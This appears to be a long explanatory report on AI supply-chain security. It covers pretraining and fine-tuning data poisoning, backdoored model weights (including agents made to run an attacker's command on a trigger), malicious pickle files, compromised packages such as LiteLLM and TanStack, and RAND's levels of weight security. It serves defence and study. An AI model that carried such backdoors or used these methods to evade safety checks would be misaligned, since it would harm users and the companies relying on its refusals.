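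The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights described earlier). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. This is a common estimate of the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently, and it meant the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

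Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to produce a harmless behaviour, in which the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after fine-tuning. They scored the output by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

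The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the 600-million-parameter one.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data this is at each size, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to control 0.1% of it.

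| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents takes the same work however large the training data grows. As developers collect data from more websites, the attacker also has more places to plant those documents. If the attack instead needed a fixed share of the data, the attacker would have to double the poison each time a developer doubled the data, so larger models would be safer simply because of their size. Measuring poison as a share can also mislead a developer, who might dismiss 0.00016% of the data as noise.

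A fixed number of poisoned documents is probably enough because training on clean text does little to undo their effect. Training on each poisoned document adjusts the weights so that gibberish becomes more likely to follow the trigger. The trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so the billions of other tokens barely weaken this link. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data.

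A smaller experiment supports part of this explanation. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

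The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning experiments that tested a harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But they note that researchers know less about how an attacker would gain access to fine-tuning data in practice.

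The figure of 250 comes from tests on models with at most 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that makes the model produce nonsense. Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model, or for a complicated behaviour such as finding and stealing files. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pre-trained models through realistic safety training.

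The figure of 250 documents also does not apply directly to website comments. Graf and colleagues used it to estimate how many pages an attacker would need, but their comments averaged 37.5 words on a page of other text, whereas the documents in Souly's experiment were mostly poison. An attacker who relied on comments would probably need many more than 250. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

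### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pre-training, developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Attackers would gain little from poisoning web data if this post-training reliably removed backdoors.

The best-known early evidence that backdoors can be hard to remove comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in language models. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. But Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the backdoors during pre-training, so their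 work did not show whether a small amount of poisoned web text could have a similar effect.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the bias they had planted in favour of a company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for that company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the preference was only 2.6 percentage points higher than in an unpoisoned model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the original effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

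*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that a harmful backdoor survived post-training on clean data and worked better in larger models. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command on the user's machine. After all the post-training, the largest model did so on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Models trained without poisoned data never did so.

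These percentages overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any one of them worked. They also apply to a trigger made of ordinary text, which a user might supply unknowingly. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, which the attacker would have to supply to the agent, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5%.

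The amount of poison was also large, at 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), or about 240 times as much as in Souly's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount, the largest model still ran the command in some cases. This extends Souly's result to a dangerous behaviour and to models that have been through post-training, but it is not an independent replication, because Rando and Carlini worked on both papers. The experiments also covered only three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence of what would happen in a commercial model.

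It is not clear why the bias faded and the backdoor did not. One possible reason is that clean conversations can shift a model's general opinions, but they never contain the trigger, so they do not train the model to ignore it. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the post-training itself, so this is only a guess. Until someone tests it, developers would be unwise to rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor they do not know about.

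### Filtering, provenance records and signed data

On 22 May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends keeping records of where data came from, as DSIT's code does. It also recommends a log of changes that people can add to but not rewrite, hashes for stored data, and digital signatures from anyone who revises the data. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it shows who approved a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

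These measures work well against tampering after collection, such as an intruder editing the shop's file of past conversations. But a signature does not show that the content was trustworthy when it was collected. If a poisoned comment is already on a page when the crawler arrives, the developer will hash and sign it with the rest of the data.

Provenance records become more useful once someone discovers the poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch for public announcements of poisoning tools, since people had disclosed all three captured sites on Reddit. However, deleting the poisoned documents does not change a model already trained on them, so the developer may have to retrain it from scratch.

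The agencies acknowledge that web data is a special problem because there is no trusted original to hash, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use it. A hospital training a small model on its own records can follow this advice, but a company building a large language model has no real substitute for the web. The agencies also suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would defeat someone who has bought one expired domain, but it would be weaker against someone who can automatically post the same material on thousands of sites.

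Some of the guidance fits poorly with later experiments. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison so that the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference in fine-tuning. The agencies also say that a sudden, dramatic change in a system's performance is more likely than a gradual one to come from an attack. That may help operators notice crude sabotage, but a backdoor need not change ordinary performance. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

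Better filters would have to check where text came from and whether it is correct. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what visitors have added. Website owners could also require people to log in before they comment. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts and testing whether code works, but these checks are hard to automate. Their human annotators agreed almost perfectly with one another on which Poison Fountain documents were faulty, but the six language models they tried agreed with the annotators much less often.

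The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* concludes that familiar measures such as access control, monitoring and encryption could deal with many of the risks to AI data, because most of them are risks to any data. It makes exceptions for backdoors in neural networks and for poisoning, which calls for filtering. The exception for poisoning is right for data from the public web, because the attacker needs no access to the developer's systems and encrypting a poisoned page does not remove the poisoned content.

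However, the exception is too broad for fine-tuning and feedback data. To poison that data, an attacker needs a job, a customer account or a way into the company's storage, so vetting contractors and controlling access would remove many opportunities. The shop could also limit how many training examples come from any one customer. This limit should be a fixed number that does not rise as the collection grows, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

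The shop has less control over the model it starts from. The agencies tell buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised material. A supplier could truthfully certify this and still deliver a model with a backdoor, either because nobody had found the poisoned data or because someone had edited the weights after training.

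## Tampered models and compromised software packages

An attacker can get into a company's AI system by tampering with something the company downloads ready-made. To build its assistant, the online shop downloads a model from a public library and many software packages to run it, and its programmers may also install an AI coding tool. The model file could contain a program that attacks the shop's computer when someone opens the file. Or the file could contain no malicious code but have altered weights, which make the assistant misbehave without harming the computer. The model could also be genuine while one of the packages steals the shop's passwords. A check that catches one of these attacks may miss the others.

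### Model files that run code

To save a model, a program converts the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialisation. Loading the file reverses the process and is called deserialisation. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. One of these instructions makes Python find a function by name and call it. This makes pickle flexible enough to save almost any object, but it also lets an attacker write a file that calls a function for running system commands as soon as the file is loaded, before anyone uses the model.

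Unsafe deserialisation is an old problem in ordinary software, and Python's documentation warns programmers not to open pickle files they do not trust. The problem spread to AI development because popular training software saved model weights in pickle files, which people shared with strangers.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a self-published report, describes a file disguised as an Alibaba Qwen2 language model. The file contained no weights, only 10.2 kilobytes of pickle instructions that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. Some of the site's scanners had found no problem, and the rest had not yet finished. The download count does not show how many people opened the file, since automated systems also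 download models. A careful user might have noticed how small the file was, because even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes. However, an attacker could put the same instructions in a file with working weights.

Scanners typically read a pickle file without loading it and look for calls to functions known to be dangerous. They can miss a malicious file if the function it calls isn't on their list, and someone may download a file before its scan finishes. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs therefore warn users not to treat a repository's scan as a guarantee, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

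Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to remove the problem. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each block of numbers, its dimensions and its position in the file. Everything after the header is numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loading software. However, some models come with their own Python code, and a user who agrees to run that code is exposed even if the weights are in safetensors.

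### Models with altered weights

The safetensors format does not protect against altered weights, a risk specific to AI, because the loader copies whatever values the file contains. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against malicious code in model files, but describes a backdoor in the weights as a subtler problem because there is no malicious program for a scanner to find.

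Someone who alters a finished model can plant a backdoor with the same technique as someone who poisons web pages, but much more easily. They choose every training example themselves, so they have no filters to get past, and they can test the backdoor before publishing the model.

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery on 6 October 2026, shows how little it costs to tamper with a model. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 625 examples of a programming agent at work. In 500 of them, the agent did what the user asked. In the other 125, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and the agent fetched a script from the internet and ran it. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. The whole project, including tests on a smaller model, cost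 less than $50.

ProjectDiscovery then ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. The model issued the malicious command on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and behaved correctly on all 50 that did not. In the demonstration, the script sent the project's passwords and keys to an outside server. The weights held only the script's address, so an attacker could change what the script did months after the victim had installed the model.

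A result of 50 out of 50 could still mean a failure rate of up to about 6%, but that would make little difference to an attacker. ProjectDiscovery also claims that almost nothing companies run today would detect such a model. That may be true of tools that examine the model, but other controls could still stop the attack. For example, the agent could not have fetched the script if the company had blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses. If the agent had needed permission to run the command, a programmer might have refused.

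The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned its backdoor from 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500. It then responded to the trigger 75 to 98% of the time, depending on the training run, and its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 99% or more. ProjectDiscovery sees this as consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. But the larger model had more than eight times as many poisoned examples and a harder task, so the comparison is weak evidence for that finding.

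The "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The editor finds the pattern inside the model that corresponds to refusing and subtracts it from the weights. Hugging Face hosts abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models. Users have to trust the editor, who is often a stranger, and they cannot verify the file by comparing it with the original because the weights are supposed to be different.

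A backdoor's trigger can be a concept rather than a fixed phrase. For AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at another security company planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, with one small fine-tune for each. The models had to recognise the trigger concept from many small cues. This kind of backdoor is harder to train, because the model may learn to respond to the wrong cue, but defenders have no particular string to search for.

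An attacker can also confine a backdoor to a very small part of a model. Some recent models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that is separate from the main network. Short sequences of tokens in the input determine which rows of the table the model looks up. The same sequence always leads to the same rows, so a trigger retrieves the same values whatever text surrounds it. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the computation. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing only this memory and the parameters that control it.

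The researchers first tested the attack on a small model, with 14.2 million parameters, that chose one of five tools. After the attack, the model chose the attacker's tool for 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matching inputs without it. To check that the backdoor worked through the memory, the researchers replaced the retrieved values with those from the clean model. The attack's success rate fell to 0.15%, even with the trigger still in the input. When they moved the attacked memory's outputs into the clean model, the rate was 96.6%.

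Next, they attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that Alibaba released in August 2026. They changed 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the total, to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They left the backbone and the memory table untouched. They trained a separate copy for each of two standard sets of harmful requests and added jailbreak wording to every request. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer.

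| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model was as safe as the original on these tests. The copy trained on AdvBench also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator who ran both sets of tests would have had no reason to reject it.

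This backdoor is of little use to someone who runs the model on their own computer, since they could use an abliterated version, which has had its refusals removed. It is more useful against a company that offers the model to the public and relies on the model's refusals, because an outsider who knows the trigger can bypass them.

A defender who checks only part of the model could miss the small share of altered parameters, but a hash of all the files would reveal the change. The check should also include files that contain no weights, because the same four researchers had earlier hidden a backdoor in a chat template, the small file that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects.

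### Why testing cannot certify a model

The shop might hope to find a backdoor by testing the model before using it. Suppose the attacker has chosen a trigger of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is:

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

If the shop tries ten million different guesses, its chance of finding the trigger is:

10⁷ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁸, or 8 in 100 million

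At a thousand guesses a second, the shop would need about 2,000 years to have a 50% chance of finding the trigger, even if it knew how long the trigger was and would recognise the bad behaviour.

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in a joint paper on open-weight models, quoted by Help Net Security, that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

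A defender who has the weights can search for a backdoor's trigger by measuring how small changes to the input affect the model's output, then following the changes that make suspicious behaviour more likely. The defender can also look for phrases that cause unusual activity inside the model. Researchers have recovered triggers this way from models they had backdoored themselves. The search is easiest when the trigger is a short fixed string that always produces the same response, so AISLE's concept triggers would be harder to find. If a search finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of backdoor that the method cannot detect.

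*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical argument that no practical search will find certain backdoors. It considers a customer who pays a dishonest supplier to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The paper's first method uses a digital signature scheme and can put a backdoor in any classifier. The supplier adds a hidden check for a valid signature, written into details of the input too small to matter otherwise. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. To find the backdoor by querying the model, the customer would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this in a reasonable time, and secure software updates depend on the same assumption.

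A customer who can read the model's internals might notice the extra check. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain training methods, in which the developer draws some weights at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the rest. The dishonest supplier draws the "random" weights from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret. To tell the two distributions apart, the customer would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

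Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This means that no efficient method can detect every possible backdoor, though particular backdoors may still be detectable. The stronger of the two results does not cover language models trained in the usual way. ProjectDiscovery planted its backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, with no cryptography to hide it. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction for backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data. The proof is therefore a reason to distrust anyone who claims to certify models as free of backdoors, but not to stop looking for them. In 2025, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, two of the four researchers behind the proof, published work with others on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

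### Compromised packages

A package is code that programmers download instead of writing it themselves. Most Python packages come from a public collection called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. A package usually depends on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so a tampered package can reach people who have never heard of it.

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to models from many suppliers through one interface. It had more than 95 million downloads a month when a criminal group known as TeamPCP tampered with it in March 2026, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when the group compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers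 ran Trivy automatically whenever they built a new version. Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, confirmed that the attackers got in through Trivy, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*.

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the attackers used a stolen access token to publish a malicious version on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a more aggressive one 13 minutes later. The malware searched for login keys, cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files in which programmers often keep secrets. It also installed a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way for the attackers to return. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 only because a mistake in the second version made the program copy itself until their machine crashed.

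The attackers added the malware only to the files on PyPI, so reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed it. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* also reports the maintainers' warning that any system that installed or ran the malicious versions may have exposed its passwords and access keys. For many users, these would include the keys to their accounts with model suppliers, which a thief could use at the users' expense.

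OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, counted the attack as an AI incident because LiteLLM is part of the "AI ecosystem". But the vulnerability is a software vulnerability under the test in DSIT's 2024 assessment. The malware did not alter or exploit a model, and the same attack would have worked on a package unrelated to AI, such as one for processing invoices.

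On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages for building web applications. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had taken control of the automated system that builds and publishes the packages, so they did not need a maintainer's npm password. The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other packages. By the next day, security companies had counted at least 169 infected packages, including two of Mistral's, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026).

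Mistral, a French developer of language models, was also a victim. Mistral and the attackers agree that the attackers took source code, but disagree on how much it mattered. The Russian news site CNews reports that a member of a hacking forum who claimed to belong to TeamPCP offered nearly 450 of Mistral's repositories (collections of source code) for $25,000. The attackers said they had taken about 5 gigabytes of material used to train, fine-tune, test and deploy models, and threatened to publish it if nobody paid.

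Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had briefly compromised its source-code system through one developer's device infected with the TanStack malware. It later said that the stolen data did not come from its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were unaffected. The low price fits Mistral's account better, but criminals sometimes sell cheaply to get money quickly. Neither Mistral nor the attackers mentioned stolen model weights.

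The malware infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the attackers reached a limited set of internal repositories and took some credentials from them. OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed user data, compromised production systems or altered its software. These are the company's own findings, although it hired an outside firm to help investigate.

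The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. Computers use these certificates to check that a program comes from OpenAI, so a thief might have been able to use them to pass off malware as the ChatGPT app. OpenAI found no sign of this, but it replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their applications.

OpenAI was already introducing a setting that could have prevented the infection, but the two devices did not have it yet. The setting makes the installer refuse any package version published too recently. It would also have worked against the LiteLLM attack, which researchers discovered after 69 minutes. The delay helps only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. It also holds back genuine security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

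The TanStack attack was not aimed specifically at AI companies. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got into the company's GitHub account, where it keeps source code, but not into its customers' production systems. AI developers are still attractive targets, because a stolen key may lead to unreleased models or expensive computing power.

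Attackers can also use the name of an AI product as bait. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours to users of the code editor Cursor. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension added the attacker's login key to the programmer's machine as soon as the editor loaded it. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or access keys. Cursor said that at most 5,000 of its users were affected and that Anthropic had not made the malicious version. The malware did not alter the Claude model, which would have behaved as usual.

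### Signatures and bills of materials

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a model came from before testing what it does. They recommend using digital signatures for this in a joint paper, which Scovetta (2026) announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the publisher's public certificate. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its catalogue. If a model has no signature, the two companies say users should record its integrity as an open risk.

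A signature protects well against someone altering a model on its way to the user. Fogel and colleagues built a signature checker and tested it on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the original and rejected the backdoored version. The checker would also have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who required the original developer's signature.

A signature on a model, like one on training data, does not show that the file was harmless when it was signed. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their checker would accept a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. The TanStack attack showed the same weakness in practice. GDS K S points out in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* that the malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built. The statements were accurate because TanStack's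 own build system had produced the packages while the attackers controlled it. A stolen key causes a similar problem, so OpenAI replaced certificates even though nobody had been seen misusing them.

Signatures are also less useful for modified models. If the shop downloads a version that someone has fine-tuned or compressed, the original developer's signature will not match, whether or not the changes are harmless. The person who made the changes can sign the new version, but the shop then has to decide whether to trust that person.

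A bill of materials records what a system contains. For ordinary software, it lists packages and their version numbers. An AI bill of materials adds the model, the earlier model it was built from and the datasets used in training. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a company with an up-to-date list could have looked up which of its systems used the two malicious versions instead of searching every machine.

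The list is only as reliable as the information suppliers provide. F5 Labs notes that most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data. A model's name may also not show its origins. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a study that uses Cisco's tools for tracing models, notes that NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen and others on its own or Meta's. NVIDIA documents this publicly, but a buyer who looked only at the name would not know that a flaw in Qwen might also affect a Nemotron model. The study tests whether comparing models' weights and behaviour can still reveal such relationships after further training. These comparisons could help a buyer check a supplier's list, although a shared ancestor is not evidence of a backdoor.

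Microsoft and NVIDIA do not expect checks before deployment to catch everything, so they also recommend controls around the model, such as input and output filters, access limits and human oversight. A company can update these controls faster than it can retrain a model. Suppliers of closed-weight models often provide them, but a company that downloads a model's weights has to supply its own. Microsoft and NVIDIA have a commercial interest in this advice, since Microsoft sells security tools and NVIDIA sells chips used to run open-weight models.

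On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests it developed with Microsoft and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that developers can use the tests to find weaknesses in a model and measure how well their fixes work. The tests should make models easier to compare, but a model with a well-hidden trigger could still pass. For the shop's assistant, the more dependable protection is to keep passwords out of the model's reach and require a person to approve large refunds, which limits the damage a bad model could do.

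## Theft of model weights

A digital signature shows whether someone has altered a model's weights, but not whether someone has copied them. A single unauthorised copy of a closed-weight model is enough to cause harm, and the developer may not notice the theft because the service keeps running as before.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a leading model takes large amounts of computing power, data and engineering, and the result is stored in one set of files. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the files avoids the cost of training but still needs hardware to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), but may be able to work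 it out from the files.

The thief can also remove the safeguards, as described earlier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The developer cannot recall copied weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight without the developer's consent.

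Most companies do not hold anything this valuable. If the online shop fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, a spy gains little by stealing the shop's version. The rest of this section is mainly about the few developers whose best models are closed.

### RAND's levels of attacker and defence

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, is the source of the terms that most developers and governments now use for this problem. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups:

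- running unauthorised code;
- stealing or misusing login details;
- breaking the access control system;
- going around the access control system;
- attacks specific to AI;
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as picking up a computer's electronic emissions;
- physical entry;
- supply chain attacks;
- human intelligence, such as bribery.

Only five of the 38 attack methods RAND identified are specific to AI. Two of those, model extraction and distillation, copy a model using its answers instead of its files. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods in the real world, so weight theft is mostly ordinary espionage and computer crime.

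RAND also sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged.

| Attacker | Example | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
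| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

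A system at SL1 to SL4 should "likely" stop the matching attacker, or at least most of that attacker's operations. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Insiders are in OC3 despite having far less money than a crime syndicate, because they start with access that outsiders would have to gain.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is largely good ordinary practice, with the weights kept only on servers and in guarded data centres. At SL3, the developer moves its copies of the weights to a few central systems and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. At SL5, the developer stores the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence,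 SL4 four and SL5 eight.

The levels are more useful as a vocabulary than as a measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, points out that "likely" has no probability attached. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 but have quite different chances of having their weights stolen.

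Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and added a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. An employee can give away an insight in a short conversation, so controls on copying files protect insights much less than they protect weights. A company might therefore aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. However, a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques used to build it.

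### How a thief could reach the weights

The simplest way to steal model weights is to log in as someone who has access to them. An attacker can trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a key that somebody left in a settings file, as the malware in the LiteLLM attack did. RAND describes how a breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

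An insider already has a login. A foreign agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, because SL2 includes no measures to stop them. The main defence is to limit what each person can do. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need to read the whole file, so a restricted interface can let them work without being able to copy it. The company can also require two people to approve anything more sensitive.

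Attackers can also steal weights by exploiting flaws in storage and networks, such as a badly configured server or a zero-day, which is a programming error that the software's maker does not yet know about. Extra copies of the weights are a particular risk. If a team copies the weights for an experiment and forgets to delete the copy, a thief can steal it without getting past the defences around the original. RAND therefore recommends that companies track every copy on their networks, starting at SL2.

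Physical access can bypass most of these controls. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. It also lists armed break-ins and military takeover, which are relevant because the data centre may be in a country whose government wants the model.

An attacker can also steal the weights while the model is in use. Companies can encrypt weights on a disk or while they travel over a network, but a server usually decrypts them into memory to run the model. An attacker who takes over the server can then read them without the key. A popular model runs on many servers, all day, and has to accept requests from strangers. One of RAND's AI-specific attack vectors starts with a prompt that makes the software around the model run the attacker's code, so the attacker might not need an account on the company's internal network.

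### Confidential computing and its weak points

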